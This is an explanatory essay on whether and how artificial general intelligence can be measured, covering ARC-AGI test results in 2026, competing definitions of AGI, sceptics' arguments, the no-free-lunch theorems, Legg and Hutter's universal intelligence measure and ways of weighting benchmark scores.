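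For years, developers made language models larger and trained them on more text, but their ARC-AGI-1 scores stayed low. Scores rose when models began to adapt while solving a problem. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper treats this as the main discovery of the first test. The pattern is good evidence that the puzzles measured something most benchmarks of the time did not.

ARC-AGI-2 remained difficult for the leading commercial models for about a year. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the 2025 competition on it ended in November with a top score of 24%, at a computing cost of $0.20 per puzzle. By the following March, the AI news site The Decoder considered both grid tests effectively saturated, largely because of the software developers had built around their models. Competition entrants took longer because they had to work offline with limited computing. On December 4, 2026, ARC Prize announced that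 four teams had passed 85%, the threshold for its grand prize. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% with open-source AI and no internet access, according to the team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

Every leading model initially scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 games played by two of them. The models often noticed what an action did without seeing how it served a goal. In one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 worked out that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but it never realised that it had to line up the container before pouring. Prior knowledge also interfered with learning when the models mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris and Breakout, and wasted actions following the wrong rules.

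Scores then rose very quickly. In July, Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called that model's 7.8% scandalously bad, because people do far better, but also scandalously good, because the previous OpenAI model had scored 0.43%. Alberto extended the trend and expected models to saturate the test by the end of the year. Later that month, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that Opus 5, which translated the games into algebra, had scored almost four times as high. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the December results. The table shows the official scores.

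| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | The Decoder |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Alberto |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | The Decoder |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | ARC Prize |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Faisal |

These scores come from ARC Prize's standard harness or its earlier official set-up. With a more generous harness, Astra had nearly completed the test by September, a little over five months after ARC-AGI-3's release. The Tufa Labs team won the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, but the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

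The lifetimes may be shrinking because models are getting better at learning unfamiliar things, or because developers are getting better at preparing them for this kind of test. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that training on very similar puzzles contributed to the scores on the first two versions. Both could be true, and the scores can't show how much each contributed.

### Whether a test can only refute

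At the launch in March, ARC Prize presented scores below 1% as a sign of how far AI was from human adaptability, and its paper argued that current models fell short of AGI. In September, when Astra had closed most of the gap, ARC Prize said this did not prove AGI. A sceptic may think that no score could have shown ARC Prize to be wrong.

However, ARC Prize had set this limit on its test at the launch, and a test can coherently rule out AGI without being able to confirm it. Failing an eyesight test is enough to keep someone from becoming a pilot, but passing it doesn't make someone a pilot. Similarly, ARC-AGI-3 could test for something that AGI requires without testing for everything it requires.

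The refutation depends on the premise that any AGI would pass. The premise follows almost directly from ARC Prize's definition, which requires an AGI to match people at learning new skills. Untrained people learn these games, so a system that can't learn them fails the definition. But it does not follow from OpenAI's definition, because a system might outperform people at most paid work and still do very badly at games without instructions. The low scores in March therefore counted against AGI only for people who already accepted something like Chollet's view. The gap between Astra's two scores also suggests that a low score can reflect the harness as well as the model.

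If failing the test is strong evidence that a system is not AGI, passing it must be at least some evidence that it is. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported in April that ARC Prize had presented the test as a warning of AGI, and that Chollet said any rapid improvement would be real progress towards it. How strongly a pass suggests AGI depends on how easily a system that is not AGI could also pass. Suppose an observer puts the chance that a new system is AGI at 10% and is sure that an AGI would pass. A pass raises that estimate to 69% if one in twenty systems that are not AGI would pass, but only to 18% if half of them would.

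The history of the series favours the more cautious figure. Models passed ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 without persuading ARC Prize that they were AGI, and ARC Prize (2025) said in its account of the 2025 competition that new ideas were still needed. Something short of AGI may therefore pass a third test too.

ARC Prize replies that the series measures the residual gap between current AI and human-level AGI. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper accepts that this gap is a moving target by definition and that each advance will call for a new version. This position would be empty without an end point, which Chollet supplied in December 2024 by writing that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Each new test is therefore an attempt to find a counterexample to the claim of AGI, and repeated failure to find one would gradually support the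 claim. The strength of that support would depend on how thorough the search was, because a small team of puzzle designers might run out of ideas before the gap had closed.

ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize plans to release in the first quarter of 2027, could make that standard harder to maintain. Faisal reports that it will target an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones. If ordinary people can do these tasks, the new test will continue the search for a remaining gap between people and models. But if the tasks require originality that most people lack, a model's failure will no longer show that it falls short of an ordinary human.

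### Bennett's artificial scientist

In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett sets a more demanding target. He treats intelligence as the ability to adapt with limited resources, and AGI as an artificial scientist. Such a system would have to plan and carry out useful experiments, learn cause and effect from them, and balance seeking new knowledge against using what it already has.

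Bennett shares Chollet's concern with efficiency but includes energy as well as data. ARC-AGI-3's scoring counts only moves in the game, not energy. ARC Prize publishes the cost of each run (about $26,000 for Astra with the standard harness) beside the score, but the cost does not affect the score.

Chollet and Bennett also differ over what makes a good explanation. Chollet's formula relies on shortest programs, and Bennett objects that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023), Bennett argues that a learner should prefer the hypothesis that fits the evidence while ruling out as little as possible. In experiments on binary arithmetic, learners that followed this rule generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of learners that chose the shortest hypothesis. Binary arithmetic is a very small domain,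 so the result provides little evidence about large models, but it casts doubt on program length as the natural unit for measuring intelligence.

Original science is a good test in one respect, because a system can't be trained on answers that nobody has found yet. But most people couldn't run a research programme, so a system could learn as well as an ordinary adult and still not be AGI in Bennett's sense. Even an original result can be only partial evidence. Faisal reports that ARC Prize's December announcement cited the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Anthropic's Claude. The proof was a major original result, but the question dated from 1859 and answering it required no experiments, so it did not test whether Claude could decide what to investigate or learn from the physical world.

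## The view that no test can certify AGI

Chollet and the defenders of broad performance disagree about what to test. Other researchers doubt that any test could establish AGI, for independent reasons that people often confuse. Some hold that general intelligence doesn't exist, so there is nothing for a test to detect. Some hold that calling a system intelligent partly expresses what the speaker values, and evidence can't settle what to value. Others object that even correctly certifying a system as AGI would not help anyone predict what it will change.

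### Whether there is one thing to measure

The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who studies how children learn, says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She argues that different problems need different abilities, and that some of these abilities are in tension, so a mind suited to one problem can be badly suited to another.

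The main example is a trade-off that computer scientists call explore–exploit. Trying a new restaurant every night teaches someone more about the town than returning to a favourite, but it also means more bad dinners. Gopnik (2020), in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, argues that a long, protected childhood lets humans explore widely before they have to pursue goals efficiently. Young children therefore learn fast but plan badly. A Santa Fe Institute summary of one of Gopnik's talks adds that old age suits people to caring for others and passing on culture. If these capacities conflict, it makes little sense to ask whether a child, an adult or a grandparent is the most intelligent.

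The main evidence against this view is that people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan doubts that this correlation reveals a fixed property of the mind. He told Scientific American that intelligence tests reflect what a culture currently values and teaches. Many teenagers now pass calculus classes, which hardly anyone could have done a few hundred years ago, but that doesn't make them more intelligent than their ancestors.

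Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that even humans don't have general intelligence. They say people seem general to themselves only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but computers play far better, so Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Given enough time, memory and data, they say, a brain could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time and memory, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They are right about that, but claims about AGI are usually about the much smaller range of tasks that people do or want done.

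The history of temperature offers a better reply to the sceptics. By the early eighteenth century, instrument makers were selling thermometers with numbered scales, although nobody could say what temperature was. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol one could give the same reading at two fixed points but different readings in between, and nobody knew which was right. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a scale that did not depend on any particular substance. Brewers and chemists had by then used thermometers for generations, and careful work with these imperfect instruments had helped physicists reach the better definition. Benchmarks might be like these early thermometers, in which case researchers should keep measuring and let the definition of general intelligence come later.

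The analogy shows that a measure can be useful before anyone has a good definition of what it measures, but it doesn't show that intelligence is like temperature. Early thermometers gave different numbers but nearly always agreed about which of two things was hotter, which was evidence that they measured one quantity. AI tests agree less well. Astra far outscored its predecessor on ARC-AGI-3 but only equalled it on the Intelligence Index. Developers can also train a model for a particular benchmark, which has no equivalent in measuring temperature.

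The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives a related reason for caution in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. In people, one skill often predicts similar skills. AI systems have a jagged profile: they are far above human level on some tasks and below it on others, sometimes on tasks that look almost the same. Mitchell cites Apple researchers who added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems, such as a remark that five of the kiwis somebody picked were rather small, and reported in 2025 that every model they tested did substantially worse on the altered problems. Later models may not make this mistake, but a score on the original problems would not have revealed the weakness.

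Mitchell still wants AI researchers to test their systems, but with control experiments like those used by psychologists who study babies and animals. These psychologists can't assume that their subjects think like adults, so they check whether a correct response has the expected cause. One neural network classified skin lesions accurately, partly because photographs of malignant lesions more often included a ruler. Control experiments would make tests of particular abilities more trustworthy, but wouldn't make them tests of general intelligence.

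Mitchell also questions the habit of treating a language model as an individual mind. Some scholars see these models as a cultural technology, like writing or the library, which gives people access to what others have learned. On that view, asking whether a model is as intelligent as a person is like asking whether a library is. The comparison works fairly well for a chatbot that answers questions from what people have written, but less well for a system like Astra, which can operate a computer and carry out a long task by itself.

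Some evidence also suggests that abilities are less separate in machines than in people. Brain damage can destroy a person's language but leave the ability to do mathematics or play chess intact. Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language models have no such clean separation, and that learning to predict text gave them an open-ended range of abilities. Developers may therefore be able to improve many abilities together, even if some of those abilities evolved at the expense of others.

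Even if Gopnik is right about trade-offs, the argument rules out only a single scale. Sprinting and shot-putting favour different bodies, but the organisers of a decathlon can still set a qualifying mark for each event. Testers could likewise use separate thresholds, like those *The Geometry of Benchmarks* proposes. A large enough machine might pass thresholds for both exploring and exploiting, or it might run a separate copy for each. Someone would still have to decide which abilities to include and how high to set each threshold.

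### Whether evidence can settle what counts

In the 1950s the philosopher W. B. Gallie called terms such as "art" and "democracy" essentially contested concepts. People dispute these terms endlessly without being confused about them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* applies the idea to AGI. An essentially contested term expresses approval as well as describing something. What it describes has many parts, which people can rank differently, and new cases can change how they use the term. People who use it also know that others dispute their usage. "Intelligence" has several of these features, so the paper predicts that better evidence about what AI systems can do will not by itself end the argument over AGI.

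TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* compares the question of whether AGI has arrived to whether a piece of art is a masterpiece. Two critics can agree about every brushstroke and still disagree about the answer. Similarly, when Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 in 2023, people largely agreed about what the model had done but argued about whether it counted as general intelligence, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*.

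In the notation for a full AGI claim, testing can establish the system's score s(t) and the person's score h(t) on each task. It can't establish the weight w(t), because that represents how much the task matters. Changing only the weights can move a system from above the median person to below, and more careful testing would not determine which weights to use.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* compares intelligence to health and well-being, which also involve judgments about what is desirable. It recommends treating disagreements about AGI as signs of conflicting values. It warns that the familiar term "AGI" makes people think they share a goal when they don't.

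Defenders of AGI claims can reply, as Chen and colleagues do, that vague words still have clear cases. Nobody knows exactly how few hairs make a man bald, but some men plainly are. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that engineers design language models to produce the outward signs of intelligence, so using those signs to judge the models is circular. This is a serious objection to the Turing test, but it is weaker against tests where success doesn't depend on appearances, such as writing a program that runs or a proof that is valid.

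Another weakness of the reply is that people disagree about which abilities AGI depends on, whereas everyone agrees that baldness depends on hair and disagrees only about the cut-off. A system could still be a clear case of AGI if it did at least as well as a person on every task in the universe U, because it would then satisfy the inequality whatever the weights. The argument from values is therefore strongest for systems with uneven abilities, and it will weaken if the gaps close. People could still dispute what belongs in U. Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling with them, and anyone who thinks that making coffee in a stranger's kitchen is part of general intelligence can object to leaving them out.

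AGI may not fit Gallie's account completely. One of Gallie's conditions is that the rivals share an example of the thing they are arguing about, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* leaves open whether people who argue about AGI have one. Human beings are the obvious example, but Goldfeder and colleagues deny that humans are general. Without a shared example, the rivals may be using one word for several different things, which would be easier to fix because they could use a separate word for each.

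Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI says its purpose is to build AGI, has repeatedly questioned the term. In a 2024 interview, he said he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time and expected people to disagree even about the year it arrived. Fortune (2025) reported that he had called it "not a super-useful term". According to Windows Central, he said on the Big Technology Podcast that nobody had properly defined AGI and that it might already have gone by. According to Hindustan Times, days before OpenAI released Astra, he called AGI, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term".

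Someone can have these doubts about the word "AGI" and about naming a date, and still believe that OpenAI's systems have become very general. The doubts are also convenient for OpenAI, because a company that declines to define AGI can use the word at a launch without having to meet a standard. Siegler interpreted Brockman's briefing in roughly this way. But Gopnik, who isn't selling a model, also calls AGI little more than "a very good marketing slogan", so the criticism doesn't depend on Altman's motives.

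### Whether reaching AGI would predict anything

In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, May 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even if everyone agreed on a definition of AGI and a system met it, businesses and governments could not work out what to do from that fact alone. People care about AGI because of the effects they expect it to have, but a testable definition has to describe the system itself. A system's properties are only loosely connected to its effects, which also depend on what people build around it and what they allow it to do.

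Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI would be less obvious than the atomic bomb when it arrived, and slower to have an effect. The Manhattan Project's scientists could not mistake an explosion for anything else, and the bomb affected the war almost immediately. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to change the economy because firms had to develop products, train workers and reorganise, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI.

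They find a fault in each of the usual ways to define AGI:

- A definition based on effects, such as OpenAI's, describes the state of the world and not just the system. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society would let it run large experiments on people, which no laboratory test can determine.
- A definition based on how the system works inside is hard to apply, because researchers can't easily observe understanding or reasoning. A system could also transform the economy long before its inner workings resembled a person's.
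- A definition based on test results encourages developers to raise the results without making the system more useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. Capability is what a system can do when someone gives it a task, while power is its ability to change its surroundings. An AI that can design an excellent experiment has no power to run it until someone gives it a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reject the idea that humans must lose control once capability passes some critical point. They expect businesses and regulators to keep AI under human oversight, but no test of the AI could confirm this, because it is a prediction about people.

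*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* recommends that researchers pursue many specific goals instead of a single general one, partly because a vague goal makes claims of success hard to refute. It also warns of "generality debt", in which developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. The paper concedes that a better definition of AGI might be enough, but argues that the word's cultural associations will probably keep encouraging hype, however carefully researchers define it.

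One objection to this view is that contracts and forecasts need a threshold. A forecaster can't score a prediction without a rule for deciding whether it came true, and a court can't enforce a condition if nobody can tell whether it has been met. Thresholds can be useful even if they are somewhat arbitrary. People's judgment doesn't suddenly change when they turn eighteen, but a fixed voting age is still better than arguing about each voter's maturity.

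This shows that people need thresholds, but not that they need one for AGI. natlikethat's newsletter piece *Why there is no AGI* reports that Microsoft and OpenAI removed the AGI clause from their agreement in April 2026 and replaced it with a fixed date in 2032. Fletcher and Khan (2026) warn in *Pathways to AGI* that such clauses may give the parties an incentive to delay a declaration or let the definition drift. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want early warning of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. Because, as they point out, a system could be AGI without being close to recursive self-improvement, or close to it without being AGI, a warning system would need its own threshold.

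Their claim that a declaration of AGI has no implications for planning is still too strong. They acknowledge that a declaration can affect investment and a company's market share, so competitors and investors have reason to pay attention. Some of their evidence is also out of date. In 2025 they noted that no company had released a useful AI agent for booking travel. Astra's launch demonstrations included booking a tennis court while searching for food, according to Hindustan Times. A demonstration is not widespread use, but it suggests that technical obstacles can disappear faster than their examples implied.

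The narrower claim that the label "AGI" adds little to more specific information still holds. An employer deciding whether to use a system needs to know how reliably it does the work and what it costs. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the computer scientist Ben Recht doubts that it matters whether a model is generally intelligent. The article suggests that cost per task might matter far more.

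### Whether the mathematical proofs of 2026 change the argument

In February 2026, Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro argued that the objection to benchmark scores also applies to correct solutions to open mathematical problems. AI systems have since helped to solve much harder problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. The proofs make it hard to argue that these systems can only repeat what people have already worked out. They do less to weaken the case against a certifying test, because a system could be a superb mathematician and still be poor at the kinds of thinking that Gopnik sees in children and grandparents. The proofs also raise the score on one kind of task without showing how much that task should count.

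They are a bigger challenge to Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Mathematicians can use a valid proof as soon as they have checked it, without waiting for an industry to reorganise, so a new capability affected this field almost at once. But nobody had to decide whether Claude was AGI before using the proof, and a test of mathematical ability would have predicted this better than a test of general intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that producing new findings is not the bottleneck in science. Equally rapid effects in medicine or manufacturing, where people have to run trials and build things, would be much stronger evidence against their view.

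## Which tasks count

The claim that a system can do most of the tasks a human can do doesn't refer to a definite population of tasks. Nobody has a list of these tasks, people disagree about how much each should count, and a task has no natural boundary. A tester therefore can't draw a random sample of them and use it to estimate how a system would do on the rest. A pollster can use a sample to estimate how many adults in a country own a phone because adults are distinct, each counts once, and the pollster has a list of them or something close to one.

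### No list, no unit and no weights

Because tasks have no fixed boundaries, the share of them that an AI system can do depends on how the work is divided. Suppose an office manager lists ten tasks that an assistant does, and an AI system does all of them well except correspondence, so it can do 90% of the tasks. A second manager lists the same work but counts letters to each of ten kinds of recipient as a separate task. The system can now do nine of nineteen tasks, or 47%, although neither the system nor the work has changed.

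Goldfeder and colleagues also conclude that nobody can assess OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, because a tester would have to keep up with an ever-growing set of tasks. Wages could supply weights for paid work, but machines change the wages. Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared computing to a flood rising over a landscape of human skills, covering the lowlands first and driving out human calculators and record clerks. Once a machine does a job cheaply, employers stop paying people to do it, and the job counts for little in a total weighted by wages, so a system could keep improving while its share of "economically valuable work" stayed the same.

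When people list tasks that require intelligence, they tend to include only tasks that humans can do. Yampolskiy compares this to a drunkard who looks for lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. Neural networks can estimate a person's age and sex from a photograph of the retina, which no unaided human can do, and few such lists would have included that task. A researcher can reasonably ignore tasks like this when testing whether a machine matches humans, but not when testing whether it is general in the literal sense.

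### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

A test of general intelligence has to choose its tasks, because if it counted every possible problem equally, all learners would get the same average score on unseen examples. Suppose a learner sees the digits 0, 1, 0, 1 and has to predict the next one. Most people would say 0, but as many of the possible sequences continue with 1 as with 0. Averaged over all of them, a learner that expects patterns to continue is right half the time, and so is one that always expects them to break. Mathematicians have generalised this in the no-free-lunch theorems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes one version, in which every learner averages 50% on unseen examples across all problems with two possible answers.

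David Wolpert, who proved early versions of the theorems, gives a stranger example in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). A scientist tests several learning methods on held-back data and uses the one that did best. A colleague runs the same tests and uses the one that did worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the colleague's predictions are just as good. As the example shows, the theorems also cover procedures for choosing among algorithms, because such a procedure is itself an algorithm. An AI able to choose among many algorithms would therefore not escape the theorems, contrary to Yampolskiy's suggestion.

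Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorems against definitions of AGI that cover anything computable. They argue that a system with finite energy will do better on a limited set of tasks if it concentrates on them than if it spreads its effort over infinitely many. They then reject definitions with a narrower scope because these aren't general. The argument against the broad definitions is sound. Their objection to the narrower ones is mostly about the word "general", though they reply that wording matters when it names the goal of a whole field.

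A thought experiment by Yann LeCun, one of Goldfeder's co-authors, shows why counting all problems equally is odd. LeCun imagines a device that randomly shuffles the roughly one million nerve fibres running from each of an infant's eyes to the brain. The signal would contain the same information, but LeCun is sure the child would never learn to see as well, because the brain's wiring relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image. Since there are vastly more shuffled arrangements than ordinary ones, a test that counted each arrangement equally would rate human vision as nearly worthless.

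In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint give the exact condition under which the theorems hold for problems where an algorithm searches for the best of many options. All algorithms perform equally well on average across a finite set of such problems if and only if every problem is equally likely and shuffling the values of the options in any problem gives a problem that is also in the set. They report that the kinds of problem people face in practice are unlikely to meet this condition.

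Goldblum and colleagues looked for what real problems have in common. Real data is highly compressible, meaning that a program much shorter than the data can reproduce it, while nearly all randomly generated data is not. They took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays, rearranged them as images, and gave them to neural networks designed for computer vision. Although the tables had no spatial structure, the networks fitted the correct answers more readily than random ones. Even untrained language models with random parameters favoured simple sequences. This is good evidence that one kind of learner can suit a very wide range of real problems.

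Wolpert cautions that showing real problems are not equally likely doesn't show which learner suits them. An algorithm's performance depends on how well its strengths match the probabilities of the problems it will face. His formula multiplies the two together and adds up the results, just as the full AGI claim multiplies scores s(t) by weights w(t). The theorems show that "good at problems in general" has no meaning until someone specifies the weights, but they are no obstacle to building AGI.

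### Weighting every environment by its simplicity

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter supplied some in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measure it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π), summed over every μ in E.

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that answers each action with an observation and a reward.
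- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

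Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter couldn't weight all environments equally because there are infinitely many, which is also why, they argue, the no-free-lunch theorems do not apply to their measure. They justify favouring simple environments by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. People asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer counts as wrong on intelligence tests.

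The measure fits some intuitions about generality. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of rewarded actions scores higher because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

But the weights favour simple environments so heavily that most of what people want from AGI barely counts. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine the score. A full description of a law firm or a call centre would surely take far more than 100 bits, so a system's performance there would hardly affect its universal intelligence.

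As with Chollet's measure, nobody can calculate the score exactly, but researchers have built approximations. In the C-Test, which José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague developed in the 1990s, people or machines complete letter sequences, each with a calculated complexity. The sequence "a, d, g, j", which continues with m, has a complexity of 9, and harder sequences reach 14. A later test by Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, which the AGI Society lists among the proposed measures of general intelligence, uses automatically generated interactive environments. Both tests replace the full set of environments with a manageable sample, so the rule that generates the sample determines which tasks count.

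### How the reference machine can reverse the verdict

The reference machine works like a programming language, and a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Bennett raised this objection to Chollet's formula. But a translator between two languages has a fixed length, so switching machines changes any complexity value by at most a constant number of bits. Legg and Hutter argue that this constant will be small for any reasonable machine, so the choice of machine will barely affect complexity.

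Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of weights can greatly change an agent's intelligence score. They describe an environment in which one first action brings the maximum reward forever and the other brings none, and they give this environment 99.9% of the total weight. An agent that starts with the right action scores above 0.999, while one that starts with the wrong action scores below 0.001, however well it would do in other environments. Every other environment keeps a thousandth of its previous weight, which is equivalent to making its program only about ten bits longer.

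Leike and Hutter apply the same trick to AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when the test uses its own reference machine. Whatever reference machine AIXI is built on, they can construct another on which AIXI scores almost zero while the best agents score almost 1. For any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, they can also construct a machine on which it scores nearly as high as any agent can. They conclude that the measure is entirely subjective.

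Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, which is an obvious reason not to use them in a test, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to find one by comparing the lengths of the programs that different machines need to simulate each other, and proved that this method gives no stable answer. A tester could require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but would then have to choose the standard. The most ambitious attempt to avoid choosing tasks by hand therefore depends on choosing a language, which has the same effect as choosing the tasks. The result does not show that every ranking of agents is arbitrary, because many reasonable machines might give similar rankings for most agents.

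### The same scores under different weights

The weights matter just as much with ordinary benchmarks. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra gives results on dozens of tests. The table shows five of those results combined in three ways.

| Benchmark | OpenAI's category | Astra's score | Equal weights | Emphasis on mathematics | Emphasis on automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Academic | 97.6% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
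| OSWorld 2.0 | Computer use | 72.6% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Computer use | 59.3% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 57.9% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AutomationBench | Professional | 41.4% | 20% | 10% | 60% |
| Weighted total | | | 65.8% | 81.7% | 53.6% |

A mathematician and an office manager could each defend the weights that suit their own work, and their totals for the same model would differ by 28 points.

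The totals also treat a percentage point as equivalent on every test, although the scores measure different things. The FrontierMath figure is the share of very hard mathematics problems solved. The OSWorld figure includes partial credit and covers only the tasks that work without an internet connection. Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, accept a weighted average across tasks only if testers put the scores on a common scale and correct for each task's size and complexity. They call the search for a single test or standard battery "futile" and first want a theory of tasks that explains how tasks differ and how to construct new ones. Chemists can choose representative samples because they have a similar theory of substances.

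Changing the weights doesn't always change which model ranks higher. Astra scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on all five benchmarks in the table, so it ranks higher under any weights. Its comparison with Claude Fable 5.1 does depend on the weights. The launch page gives both models' scores on FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench, AutomationBench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. Astra leads on the first three, but Fable leads on Humanity's Last Exam by 65.0% to 57.2%. With equal weights, Astra's average is higher, at 63.5% to Fable's 60.0%. If Humanity's Last Exam carries half the weight and the others share the rest equally, Fable is narrowly ahead.

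### Whether a general factor makes the choice matter less

The choice of tasks would matter much less if one underlying ability produced good results on all of them. A doctor can take a patient's temperature in the mouth or under the arm because both readings depend on the same body heat. Considerable evidence points to something similar in AI. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that benchmark scores are highly correlated, even across apparently different subjects.

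Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses this pattern to combine many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. It predicts a model's score as

score = σ(a · (C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The method then finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results. It can place two models on one scale even if they never took the same test, provided that other models connect the tests they did take.

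Epoch AI considers two explanations for the correlation. AI models may have a general factor, like the one psychologists infer from people's intelligence test scores. Or companies may work on many subjects separately before each release, perhaps by buying training data for each, so that the scores rise together without a common cause. Some results favour the first explanation. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI has not disclosed, and developers are unlikely to have trained them on it. Models also write large programs nearly as well in obscure programming languages as in popular ones.

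The separate-work explanation would leave much less reason to trust the index outside the tested subjects, because a new task that no company had worked on would not benefit from progress elsewhere. The correlation alone can't distinguish between the two explanations, since both predict it. Growth in training compute also predicts the correlation, and the studies cited by Hendrycks and colleagues linked that growth to many capabilities at once.

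A strong correlation across many models can also hide large differences between two of them. OpenAI's launch page reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.8% and Astra 74.1% on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which OpenAI also lists under coding, Gemini scored 19.1% and Astra 57.9%. When each model's capability is reduced to a single number, such differences count as errors in the fit. Some of the differences may come from the test set-up, since *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that the results Epoch AI collects from elsewhere often use different harnesses for different models. Epoch AI did the work in that paper with researchers and funding from Google DeepMind, and calls it an early attempt.

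Even a perfect general factor would not be enough to settle an AGI claim. Because test scores are correlated, a model that beats other models on one test will probably beat them on the next. But an AGI claim compares models with people, whose strengths may be quite different. Even if every improvement in AI raised scores on mathematics and office work together, a model could surpass the best mathematicians long before it matched an average clerk at office work.

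Researchers have tried using several scales instead of one. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues rate test questions on 18 scales by how much reasoning, specialist knowledge and so on each question demands. From the results of 15 language models, they estimate how demanding a question each model can handle on each scale, and use this to predict its success on new questions. This is close to the theory of tasks that Bieger and colleagues wanted, because a demand level means the same thing in every benchmark. The method would let two people with different weights use the same measurements, although it does not supply the weights.

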